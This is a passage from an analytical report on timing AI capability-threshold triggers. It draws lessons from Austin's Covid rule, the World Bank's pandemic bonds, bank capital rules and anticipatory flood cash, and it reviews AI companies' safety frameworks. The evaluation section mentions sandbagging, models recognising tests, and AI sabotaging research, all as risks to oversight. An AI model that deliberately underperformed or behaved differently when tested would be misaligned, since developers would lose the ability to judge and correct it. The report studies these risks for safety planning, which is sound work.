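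When the trigger fires, people also have to believe that it matters. At 21% of H there may be no harm. H is nine months away at that point, but someone who extends the current slope in a straight line expects to reach it in almost 22 months, and so thinks there is more than a year to spare. Teichman and Zamir worry that judges could make the same mistake and strike down strict early measures as disproportionate because the problem still looks negligible. Stephens and colleagues note that decision makers tend to adapt after an extreme event, when affected communities press them to act.

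A commitment made in advance helps with this last problem, because no one then has to persuade people to act while the danger looks small. But it doesn't correct a trigger set too high or a lead time that is too short.

Commitment prevents procrastination, but it can worsen the effects of exponential growth bias. It locks in people's choices when they are worst at judging growth, as Goda and colleagues warn about savers.

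In the AI example, the committee's forecast improves too late to help. A year before capability reaches H, a committee that extends the current slope expects capability to be only 38% of H a year later. Three months before, it expects 90%. That forecast is nearly right, but the committee needs six months to decide on the protections and install them. A saver who discovers the error late can still save more, but a developer that has lost six months can make up the time only by pausing.

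Goda and colleagues made their argument about savings and did not test it on people who set safety thresholds. It still suggests that developers should commit to a method for calculating the trigger instead of a fixed percentage. They could recalculate the trigger after each test and lower it immediately if growth speeds up or the work takes longer than expected. Raising it should be harder and could, for instance, require an independent check, because a developer under commercial pressure has an incentive to believe that growth is slowing.

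### Where the formula fails

The formula works only on a measure where "twice as much" has a meaning, so 21% of the dangerous score is not a meaningful trigger on an index that rises by points. The drafter can instead estimate how far the index will move in nine months. Epoch AI's index has recently risen 14 points a year, so the trigger would be 10.5 points below the dangerous score, if that score is known.

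Some capabilities are hard to detect until they are nearly complete. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, model a cyberattack as a chain of stages that must all succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each stage. They use results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A model with a 90% chance of completing each step would complete the whole attack 3% of the time. At 95% per step it would succeed 19% of the time, and at 98%, 52%. A drafter who tracked only completed attacks would see almost no successes until shortly before the model became dangerous. The chance per step gives an earlier warning, but it cannot keep doubling, so the drafter would have to estimate how long it will take to rise from one level to another.

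Anterola and colleagues propose expected harm as a common scale for misuse:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They then multiply the extra harm due to AI by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's servers and can be higher for one whose weights anyone can download. H therefore depends partly on how the model is released. If releasing the weights doubled the harm at every level of capability, and harm were proportional to capability, H would halve. The trigger would have to halve too, and capability would reach it four months earlier.

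For cyberattacks, this method produces numbers, but Anterola and colleagues chose illustrative values for the chances of success and the release factors. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set any numerical threshold. Halving or quartering H makes no sense until someone can roughly estimate H. A developer can still estimate how long its protections will take to put in place, and it has a reason to start work if it cannot rule out that the danger will arrive sooner.

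For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose measuring the usual rate of AI progress and acting when a new model clearly breaks the trend, instead of using a level of harm. This kind of threshold doesn't require an estimate of H, but it can only be triggered after progress has sped up. By then the doubling time has shortened, so triggers that developers calculated from the old one are too high. If the doubling time falls from four months to three, a trigger at 21% of H leaves less than seven months for nine months of work.

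## Automatic triggers in public health, banking and disaster aid

A correctly calculated trigger can still fail if it depends on the wrong measurement, or if nobody has the money or authority to act when it fires. This section covers four cases in which a number was meant to set off a response without a new debate: the World Bank's pandemic bonds, capital rules for American banks, cash payments ahead of a flood in Bangladesh, and a lockdown rule in Austin, Texas. The flood payments mostly arrived in time, but the bonds and the capital rules acted too late. The evidence from Austin comes mainly from simulations.

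### Hospital admissions in Austin

Austin issued a stay-at-home order on 24 March 2020, and Texas forced it to relax several restrictions on 1 May. City and county leaders asked modellers when the city should lock down again. *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges* (Duque, Morton and colleagues, 2020) recommended tracking the number of Covid-19 patients admitted to the area's hospitals each day, averaged over seven days. The city would lock down when the average passed 80, a limit that rose to 215 at the end of September. It would reopen once the average had fallen below the limit and Covid-19 patients filled less than 60% of the 3,240 beds available for them.

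Duque and colleagues derived these limits from the epidemic's growth and the hospitals' capacity. They fitted a model to local hospital data and assumed that transmission would be 90% below its original level during lockdowns and 40% below it between them. They then used 300 simulated epidemics to find the limits that required the fewest days of lockdown while keeping the risk of overfilling the hospitals at 1% or less. Like the margin formula, the simulations allow for growth after the trigger is reached. In the main forecast, the city locked down in mid-June but the number of patients did not peak until late July, so the trigger had to leave room for more than a month of rising numbers.

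| Policy up to September 2021 | Days of lockdown | Expected deaths | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent lockdown | 555 | 81 | Within capacity |
| Lockdown when admissions pass the limit | 135 | 2,929 | Within capacity |
| No lockdown after 1 May 2020 | 38 | 2,957 | 80% over capacity |

The trigger hardly reduces expected deaths compared with no further lockdown, because it was meant to protect hospitals, not to prevent infections. The comparison also understates deaths under no further lockdown, because it leaves out the extra deaths expected when about 23,000 patients cannot get critical care.

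A limit of 50 admissions a day, instead of 80, would also have protected the hospitals, but it would have added more than 150 days of lockdown. The limit of 80 depended on the city cutting transmission to elderly and other vulnerable people by 95%. If the city cut it by only 80%, the right limit was 30, and the city would spend about 350 days in lockdown. Duque and colleagues therefore planned to monitor the epidemic daily and recalculate the limits if their assumptions failed. They also assumed that people would comply with a lockdown immediately, and any delay would require a lower limit.

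They chose hospital admissions as the trigger because case counts depend on how many people get tested, and deaths come later than admissions. Admissions lag behind infections, but they rise before hospitals are full. The intensive care count that British scientists proposed as a trigger in March 2020 would have risen later than admissions.

Austin turned the method into a five-stage chart with milder restrictions before a lockdown, and published daily admissions alongside the thresholds. City leaders kept the right to depart from the chart. Duque and colleagues gave the example of an outbreak confined to a nursing home, which could push admissions over the threshold without threatening the rest of the city. According to *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, the thresholds were still guiding policy in May 2021. Officials evidently found them workable, but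 how many deaths or days of lockdown they prevented can only be estimated by simulation, because there was no identical city without them for comparison.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

After the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the World Bank set up a fund to send money to the poorest countries during large outbreaks. Part of the fund worked as insurance. In 2017 the Bank sold bonds and similar contracts to investors, who collected premiums from donor countries and stood to lose money if an outbreak met certain conditions. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists six for a coronavirus, all of which had to hold:

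- At least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
- There were at least 250 cases.
- At least 250 people had died in countries eligible to borrow from the Bank.
- Confirmed cases made up more than 20% of the total.
- More than one country had 20 or more deaths.
- Cases in eligible countries were growing exponentially.

The outbreak officially began on 31 December 2019, so the waiting period ran until 23 March 2020, according to Euromoney's *When will coronavirus Covid-19 trigger the World Bank’s pandemic bond?* On 9 April AIR Worldwide, the company that checked the conditions, found that growth in the eligible countries was not yet exponential. Gulf Times' *Deadly virus fails to trigger World Bank’s pandemic* reports that Covid-19 had by then killed more than 100,000 people worldwide. A week later AIR Worldwide found that all the conditions had been met. On 27 April, almost 17 weeks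 after the official start, the fund allocated $195.84 million to 64 countries. The last of the money reached them by the end of September.

A fixed waiting period is the same length however fast an outbreak grows. If cases double every five days, one case becomes more than 100,000 in 12 weeks. The rule also withheld the money until growth was proven, which added further delay because AIR Worldwide needed two weeks of data and another three days to report. At the same doubling time, cases increase tenfold in those 17 days.

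The World Bank points out that its poorest members had reported only 4,653 cases, 0.62% of the world total, when the conditions were met. On those figures, the trigger fired early in the epidemic for the countries it was meant to help, although countries that test few people also report few cases. But the money then took weeks or months to arrive. It could not be spent on preparedness or go to a country without cases of its own, even if a neighbour had an outbreak.

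The World Bank's pandemic bonds paid out as insurance, giving countries nearly twice the $107.2 million that donors had spent on premiums, but they failed as a means of rapid response. The Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank pandemic bond instrument fails in COVID-19 response* (2020) reached that judgment while the payout was still pending or just beginning. The World Bank did not renew the bonds when they expired in July 2020.

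Nobody could waive a condition, because AIR Worldwide's findings were binding on both the Bank and the investors. *Managing basis risks effectively* (Thompson and Gibbins, 2026) explains that such contracts are rigid because investors will take on a risk only if they can calculate it, which requires an objective trigger fixed in advance. The fund also had separate cash that a steering body could release at its discretion. The fund used this cash to pay $61.4 million towards fighting Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and 2019, and transferred the money within days of each approval.

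### Capital ratios in American banking

A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if it sold its assets and paid its debts. If losses use up the capital, a government insurance fund covers insured depositors. Since 1991, American law has required supervisors to take "prompt corrective action" when capital falls below set ratios. During the financial crisis that began in 2007, a bank counted as undercapitalised if, for example, its total capital was below 8% of its assets, weighted by risk. It then had to limit its growth and submit a plan to restore its capital. Once its tangible equity, the most basic form of capital, fell to 2% of assets, supervisors normally had 90 days to close the bank or take control of it.

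The procedure was meant to deal with failing banks while they still had some capital, to keep losses to the insurance fund low. *Bank Regulation* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that more than 300 insured institutions had failed since 2007, costing the fund almost $60 billion. From 2008, every bank that went through the procedure because of low capital and then failed caused the fund a loss. As a share of assets, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had not gone through it.

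GAO blamed the reliance on capital. A bank that makes reckless loans may report healthy capital for years, because it does not deduct the losses until borrowers stop paying or it admits that they will. Problems with a bank's loans, earnings or management usually appear before its capital drops, and by the time capital drops, the bank may be beyond rescue. GAO tested measures of asset quality and liquidity and found that they helped predict failure and were better at identifying the banks that failed without ever going through the procedure.

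GAO's comparison of losses covers only banks that failed, so it leaves out any failures the procedure prevented. Some banks may have raised capital to stay above the ratios or recovered after supervisors stepped in, and regulators told GAO that the rule encouraged banks to hold more capital. But for the banks that did fail, the procedure did not achieve what Congress wanted.

The law let supervisors act before capital fell, and they often knew that something was wrong. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a watch list, on average for over a year. In many cases supervisors still took no enforcement action, or took it only in the last days before the bank failed or fell below the ratios.

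GAO recommended that bank regulators consider adding triggers based on something other than capital. The regulators agreed, and in 2013 they raised the capital ratios, but by June 2015 they had done nothing further about the other triggers. Higher ratios trigger action sooner, but capital is still a lagging indicator, and raising the ratios doesn't help while a bank's reported capital remains too high to set off the trigger.

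### Cash before a flood in Bangladesh

In 2020, United Nations agencies tried paying people before a disaster. Their plan, *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020), covered five districts along the Jamuna River and relied on forecasts for a single gauging station. It had two triggers:

| | Forecast | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness | More than a 50% chance, ten days ahead, of a flow above 100,000 cubic metres a second, as seen about once in five years | Agencies chose and contacted households |
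| Activation | Water more than 0.85 metres above the official danger level, five days ahead | Agencies sent the money |

The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) had set aside $5.34 million, and officials had approved the spending and the paperwork beforehand. A Red Cross team checked the forecasts twice a day. Once the team confirmed a trigger, the agencies could start immediately. The UN's senior official in the country could call a meeting, but only to discuss the situation and coordinate the work.

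The readiness trigger fired on 4 July and the activation trigger on 11 July. CERF released the money within hours, according to the Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh*. The World Food Programme made its first payments on 14 July, three days before the forecast peak at the gauging station. In all, 23,434 households received 4,500 taka each (about $53, or enough for two weeks' food). The river peaked later in many villages, so the average household had the money a week before its local peak. After the severe flood of 2019, comparable aid arrived 100 days after the peak.

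The speed reduced coverage. Under the plan, the World Food Programme was to pay 55,500 households. The agency had time to hire only one mobile-money company, so it could pay only people with a working account there. The last payments went out on 30 July, almost two weeks after the predicted peak.

Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Early?*, used the households without a working account as a comparison group. They interviewed 6,803 households that the agency had selected for payment and 2,235 that it had excluded.

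| Outcome | Excluded households | Difference for households selected for payment |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuated livestock before the peak | 17% | 23% more likely |
| An adult went a whole day without food during the flood | 29% | 62% less likely |
| Children had three meals the previous day, three months later | 80% | 5% more likely |
| Life satisfaction out of 10, three months later | 2.0 | 19% higher |

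After five months, the differences in children's meals and life satisfaction had disappeared, but adults in the households selected for payment were eating better. The figure for days without food is based on what people remembered five months after the flood.

The agency did not choose the households at random, and those it paid were slightly better educated. The results held up when Pople and colleagues allowed for this, though some became weaker among people with no schooling. A bigger limitation is that the comparison group was offered no cash, so the study cannot show how much of the benefit came from paying early. The best evidence that timing mattered is that households took protective steps that would have been impossible after the flood. Among those paid on 14 July, each extra day between payment and the local flood peak also seemed to improve life satisfaction and children's meals,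 but neither result was statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

### False alarms and late alarms

Anyone who acts on forecasts will have false alarms. Thompson and Gibbins explain that if a trigger fires at a 75% chance of disaster and the forecasts are reliable, the disaster will not happen a quarter of the time. They object to the term "false alarm" because it makes a normal part of the system sound like a malfunction. But the aid workers they interviewed reported that false alarms and missed disasters both reduce trust.

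The Bangladesh planners had checked their triggers against past data. Both triggers had fired in 40% of cases, only the readiness trigger in another 30%, and only the activation trigger, without the ten-day warning, in the remaining 30%. About three in seven readiness alerts would not have been followed by activation, and about three in seven activations would have caught the agencies unprepared. These figures compare the two triggers with each other and don't measure how often a flood followed.

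The *Pilot phase Review* (2025) by the international Red Cross federation (IFRC) reports that national societies activated five of the federation's simplified plans between 2022 and June 2025. The forecast hazard arrived in three cases (a cold wave in Kazakhstan, floods in Nigeria and a heatwave in Greece), but the floods forecast in Nepal and Djibouti did not. In two of the three cases where the hazard arrived, the societies activated the plan much later than intended and lost part of the time to help. Five activations are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that a forecast trigger can be late as well as wrong.

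Nepal is a useful check on the Bangladesh result because CERF used the same design in both countries. Nepal's readiness trigger fired on 2 October 2022 and its activation trigger on 7 October. Scott (2023), in *How Can Anticipatory Action Reach Scale and Sustainability?*, reports that households got help within two weeks, much faster than usual but after the flood had begun. The agencies needed more than the few days' warning that the forecast gave them.

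A false alarm does relatively little harm in schemes that send aid before a disaster. Pople and colleagues point out that even if a predicted flood never comes, the money still goes to poor households, who mostly spend it on food. An unnecessary lockdown or the closure of a sound bank has no similar benefit.

### What went with early action

| Rule | Indicator | Money committed beforehand | Conditions for action | Discretion | Timing |
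|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | Admissions: behind infections, ahead of full hospitals | Not part of the rule | One | City could delay; state could overrule | In time, in simulations |
| Pandemic bonds | Lagging: deaths and spread | Yes | Six | None | Late |
| Bank capital | Lagging | Not part of the rule | One ratio is enough | Supervisors could act early | Late |
| Bangladesh | Leading: flood forecast | Yes | One | Very little | Mostly early |

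Of the differences between these triggers, the choice of indicator matches the results best. The bonds and the capital rules both depended on harm that had already happened. Austin's indicator also lagged behind infections, but the modellers allowed for the lag when they set the limit. A lagging indicator can therefore work if someone has calculated how much the quantity it tracks will still grow after the trigger fires, and if the indicator moves early enough to leave time to respond.

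Committing money in advance helped in Bangladesh but not with the bonds. It shortens the time between the trigger and the response, which is of little use if the trigger comes months late.

A trigger that requires several conditions fires only when the last one is met. If each of six conditions independently has a 90% chance of being met by the time the money is needed, all six will be met in time only 53% of the time. In a real epidemic, cases, deaths and spread rise together, so the odds are better, but each added condition can still only delay the payment. A trigger that requires any one of several conditions fires sooner but causes more false alarms.

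Four cases cannot establish a general law. They are not a random sample, and they differ in several ways at once, which makes it impossible to isolate the effect of any one feature. The success in Bangladesh owed much to unusually accurate river forecasts, built on decades of investment. Floods there are also frequent enough to test a trigger against past events, while the bonds faced only one coronavirus pandemic.

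The consequences of a false alarm may also explain part of the pattern. Designers can accept a leading indicator when a mistake means giving $53 to a poor family. When a mistake means closing a bank or wiping out an investor's capital, they have reason to demand stronger evidence, which usually comes later. Designers may therefore choose lagging indicators because they are reluctant to act, in which case changing the indicator would not be enough. The regulators' slow response to GAO's recommendation is consistent with this explanation.

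The bonds and the capital rules were triggered automatically but not early, because both required evidence of harm first.

### When a rule meets something its authors did not foresee

Fixed rules can only cover events that the people writing them imagine. Thompson and Gibbins compare them with the Start Fund, an aid fund in which a committee of experts decides when to release money. The committee has acted ahead of a disease outbreak in Madagascar and a surge of migrants in Costa Rica, for which nobody had a reliable forecasting model. It can also consider how much money is left, or whether people are still recovering from the last disaster. But committees are slower and less consistent than fixed rules, and their members have their own biases. If members have to judge a growing number afresh each time, exponential growth bias can affect their decisions again. Thompson and Gibbins base their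 comparison on six interviews and 28 survey responses, which they do not treat as representative.

In 2022 CERF added some discretion to its flood triggers in Nepal and Bangladesh by letting the local UN coordinator's office stop a payment. Scott reports that once in Nepal, the forecast met the thresholds but the flooding quickly subsided. The office held back money that would have been paid out under a strict rule, leaving it available for a much bigger flood later. Aid agencies welcomed the change, and some wanted more discretion, including the power to pay when the thresholds have not been met. Scott warns that discretion either to stop a payment or to make one needs clear procedures.

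The banking record is the strongest argument against relying on discretion alone. Supervisors had the power to act, a legal duty to limit losses and, in many cases, more than a year of warning, yet they tended to wait. The freedom to act before a trigger is useful, but on this evidence it does not replace setting the trigger early.

Letting officials stop a response also risks losing lead time. In Nepal, the office could see that the water had gone down. An official looking at a small number that doubles every week has no comparable proof that the alarm was false, and looking for it takes time. It therefore matters whether the response goes ahead when nobody decides. Scott describes the Nepal mechanism in one place as a power to pause a payment and in another as a requirement to confirm it. If officials must confirm, their hesitation delays the response, whereas if they can only pause it,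 the response goes ahead unless someone takes responsibility for stopping it. A short deadline for giving reasons would limit how long a pause could last.

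## What AI thresholds measure and how much margin they leave

River forecasters in Bangladesh could check their trigger against decades of floods, but AI developers have no such record for the capabilities that worry them most. Developers can lose lead time at each of four steps: naming a dangerous capability, choosing easier tests to stand in for it, running the tests at intervals, and trying to act while the results are still below the dangerous level.

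### The capabilities that companies name

Karnofsky's tripwires are real-world capabilities, such as being able to help a novice obtain a weapon, and test scores are only evidence that a model has them.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, names four such capabilities. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it significantly helps people with a basic technical background make a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the second if it lets a well-funded team develop a new kind of weapon without the help the team would otherwise need from one of a few hundred specialists. The third covers models that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth is the automation of research in fields such as weapons,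 energy and AI itself, though Anthropic currently tests only for the automation of AI research.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability levels, High and Critical, for each of three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one could create new ones. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, whose third version appeared in September 2025, also covers weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, and adds harmful manipulation.

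All three companies have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, but they look for different evidence.

| Company and level | What has to be true | Timing of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all its researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles its pace, plausibly because of automation | Present or expected |
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Present |
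| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent exists, or a new model generation takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Present or past |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has sped up AI development well beyond historical rates | Past |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Present |

OpenAI calls the superhuman agent a leading indicator and the shorter development time a lagging one. A company that waits for several months of faster progress is like a bank supervisor who waits for capital to fall. Anthropic avoids this problem in principle because its threshold also includes a doubling that the company expects but has not yet seen.

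Anthropic uses "a doubled pace" to mean two years of progress in one. Suppose effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, normally grows ninefold in a year. At the doubled pace it would grow 81-fold, and its doubling time would fall from 3.8 months to 1.9. A lead time that once contained two doublings would contain four. If the other dangerous capabilities sped up equally, a developer that had been acting at a quarter of the dangerous level would have to act at a sixteenth.

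The threshold has been hard to define. Anthropic clarified it in April 2026 and revised it again in July. The question in July was whether the threshold would be met if AI tools sped up research dramatically while overall progress stayed constant or slowed. Anthropic decided it would not, because whatever was slowing progress might continue to cancel out the help from AI. But if a chip shortage had been hiding AI's contribution, progress could jump once the chips arrived, and the threshold would have given no warning.

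Measurement error makes the threshold even harder to apply. METR's October estimate was that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, which is right at the threshold, and the plausible range extends well to either side. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

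### Limits on capability and limits on risk

A developer could instead limit the harm itself. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compared the two approaches in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold might cap how many percentage points an AI system may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. The three researchers consider risk thresholds more principled, since people ultimately care about harm. A capability threshold covers only what the model can do, but harm also depends on how many people will try to misuse it and how many of them the protections will stop.

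But nobody can yet estimate such probabilities reliably. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung therefore recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to choose capability thresholds, and then base most decisions on those. They would give risk thresholds a larger role if the estimates improved, and they think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set them.

Anthropic has moved towards judging risk directly without first solving the problem of how to estimate it. Earlier versions of its policy attached a list of required protections to each capability level. Anthropic now considers such lists too rigid for future models and asks what argument a developer should be able to make about the remaining risk. In its Risk Reports, it rates that risk in words such as "low". Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods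 exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident bound on the risk even a few months ahead.

The change makes it harder to time a response. A capability measured on a suitable scale has a doubling time, which a developer can use to calculate how long remains before the threshold. A developer cannot extrapolate from a rating of "low", which may stay the same for a year and then turn out to be wrong. A reader comparing two successive reports of such ratings cannot tell how much of the margin has gone.

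### Training compute in law

Legislators have mostly based thresholds on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which requires no test of the model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A 2023 American executive order, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models above 10^26, and California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses the same number.

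Training compute is an early indicator because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, whereas it can test for dangerous capabilities only once there is a model to test. The AI Act makes use of this by requiring developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold. Compute is also easy to measure accurately.

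Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used for the leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At 4.5-fold, it would cross the tenfold gap between the two thresholds in about 18 months. Many models also soon exceed an early threshold. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 above 10^25 operations.

However, training compute is a weak indicator of what a model can do. Epoch AI also estimated that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. On that trend, a capability that first requires 10^26 operations will require 10^25 a little over two years later, so increasingly capable models will fall below a fixed threshold. Companies can also make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer when it answers, without adding to its training compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI probably used less compute to train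 GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was the stronger model.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute thresholds as a first filter for picking out models to examine more closely, but argues that compute alone should not determine which protections a model needs. That seems right. A threshold used as a filter can be set low, because a harmless model that crosses it only has to go through a round of tests.

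### Warning tests

Warning tests are easier than the dangerous task, so a model that passes one may still be harmless. The developer then has to run harder tests, act as though the model were dangerous, or use other evidence to argue that it isn't.

Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" on its early warning tests, meant to flag when a model could reach a critical capability level before the next round of testing. The threshold therefore depends on how fast capability is growing and how much time passes between tests. If the doubling time shortens and the testing interval does not, DeepMind has to lower the threshold.

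OpenAI has shown that measuring and deciding can be quick. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI concluded from a few days of tests in August 2026 and from expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It published this conclusion the next day. OpenAI only had to find that it could not rule out these capabilities. This standard leaves more time than one that requires proof, but it produces more false alarms.

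Such a standard depends on what evidence a company accepts as ruling something out, and outsiders cannot easily check this. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 version, notes that the framework gives no details of the tests behind its thresholds.

### From a numerical buffer to an argument

The first company policies tied their testing schedules partly to growth in effective compute. Anthropic's original 2023 policy required it to test for dangerous capabilities each time effective compute grew fourfold, and every three months to catch improvements made after training. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, aimed for a test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further refinement. Anthropic also specified a buffer, so that a test would give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away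 from the threshold.

This sixfold buffer was a safety margin of 2.6 doublings, expressed as a ratio, as the formula requires. Anthropic uses ninefold annual growth in effective compute as an illustration. At that rate, a model would take almost ten months to cross the buffer. With quarterly tests, the developer would have had nearly seven months left in the worst case.

In practice, Anthropic could not tell whether it had such a buffer. The company's review of its first year under the policy (Anthropic, 2026) found that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin and could not confidently predict one with its methods. Staff had relied on rough predictions instead. The most recent tests had also finished three days late, and some had omitted basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best.

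In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the numerical buffer and extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that the three-month interval had led to rushed tests. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, let the company keep its existing protections if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, but gave no number for that distance. Version 3 replaced the testing schedule with Risk Reports every three to six months. It also loosened the promises about what would happen once a model reached a threshold.

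There were sound reasons for these changes, since a careful test is more useful than a hurried one and a made-up buffer has little value. But a longer interval between tests leaves less time to prepare protections, whatever the reason for it. If the sixfold buffer had stayed in place, moving from quarterly to six-monthly tests would have cut the worst-case time left for protections from nearly seven months to less than four. At the doubled pace in Anthropic's AI research threshold, a model would cross the whole buffer in five months, which is less than the six months between tests.

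### The margin that Anthropic's timetable requires

Version 3.4 does not state a margin, but readers can use its timetable to calculate how large one would have to be. Each Risk Report covers models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. A model that passes the trigger just after that cutoff may not appear in a report for seven months if Anthropic publishes every six months, or for four months if it publishes every three. A faster route applies to models in internal use, where Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis once it determines that a model could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed publicly.

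The policy gives no figure for how long new protections take, so the table uses an assumed seven months. Anthropic published plans for stronger safeguards against weapons misuse in October 2024 and, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, first deployed models with those safeguards seven months later, in May 2025. The two assumed doubling times for the dangerous capability are four months, which matches METR's recent time horizons, and seven months, which matches its original estimate. H is again the level at which harm becomes possible.

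| | Report every six months | Report every three months | 30-day analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest wait for an assessment | 7 months | 4 months | 1 month |
| Time to build protections | 7 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| Lead time | 14 months | 11 months | 8 months |
| Trigger if capability doubles every 4 months | 9% of H | 15% of H | 25% of H |
| Trigger if capability doubles every 7 months | 25% of H | 34% of H | 45% of H |

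These are worst cases under the published rules. Anthropic also tests models when it releases them, so it may notice a change sooner. The column for the 30-day analysis is optimistic because the 30 days begin only when Anthropic makes its determination, and the policy sets no deadline for that.

Seven months may also be too short. Anthropic already knew how to build the filters and security controls it used as safeguards in May 2025, and many of the security measures were in place when it published the plan. For a model that automates AI research, Anthropic's recommendations call for security that can withstand well-resourced attackers, possibly including states. If building that security took two years and the reports came every six months, the trigger would be below 0.5% of H at a four-month doubling time, so the developer should start work without waiting for it. By April 2026, Anthropic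 had launched what it calls "moonshot" security research projects.

### When a test runs out of difficulty

A test can measure how far a model is from a threshold only while some of the tasks are still too hard for the model. By early 2026, Anthropic had largely lost the ability to measure this distance for AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that models had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company based its finding about their capabilities mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, it concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for AI research at the time, but called the assessment more subjective than it would like. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research as low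 in August, but with less conviction, and its best task-based tests had saturated.

A staff survey has some value because the people who use a model every day know things about it that no benchmark records. But 16 answers cannot show a trend, and the respondents work for the company that wants to release the model. Staff can judge whether a model could replace them today without extrapolating, but asking them how soon it will do so brings exponential growth bias back into a process that was supposed to avoid it.

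Outside testers have the same difficulty. For an evaluation published in June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR saw the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success on an open-ended research problem. Based on these results and some information supplied by Anthropic, METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That conclusion is plausible, but the tests alone did not establish it.

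Harder tests are expensive to make because somebody has to pay skilled people to attempt the tasks. If models' time horizons double every four months, a tester who wants to stay a year ahead needs tasks eight times as long as those now just out of reach. Starting from 16 hours, that means tasks of 128 hours, or more than three working weeks.

### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Some of Anthropic's early tests left out elicitation techniques such as best-of-N sampling, in which the model makes several attempts and the tester keeps the best. For example, if a model solves a task one time in five, a single attempt gives a score of 20%, but someone who lets it try ten times and can tell which attempt worked will succeed 89% of the time. A tester who ran one attempt would therefore report that the model was far from the threshold when an attacker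 could already get close to it.

Anthropic thought the risk of having badly underestimated its models was low, and it began tracking the omissions. A tester can correct for a missing technique by running the test again. It is much harder to correct for sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability, or for a model that behaves differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI lists sandbagging as a research focus. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives as one limitation of its case that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. No fixed margin covers these problems, because the gap between a model's test performance and its ability might widen as the model improves.

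### Models in use before release

A model can speed up AI research, or sabotage it, without ever being released, so a check just before release may come too late for these risks, though it may be early enough for weapons advice. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars deployment of a model that reaches High capability until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks, and it requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level.

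Some of the strongest models are now kept permanently internal. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out that Anthropic's most capable model on the date covered by the August report was for internal use only. The Next Web reports that the company has no plans to release Model 2, the unreleased model it disclosed, so a rule triggered by release would never have applied to it.

Companies have begun to apply safety rules to the models they use internally. Anthropic's 30-day rule covers such models, and Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews in 2025 to large internal deployments of models that reach its AI research thresholds. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in a pilot that all four companies joined. Outsiders still see the most capable models late. If a company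 uses a model for three months before anyone outside can test it, and capability doubles every four months, the company's internal models are about 1.7 times as capable as those the public can examine.

### Safety cases that rest on weak models

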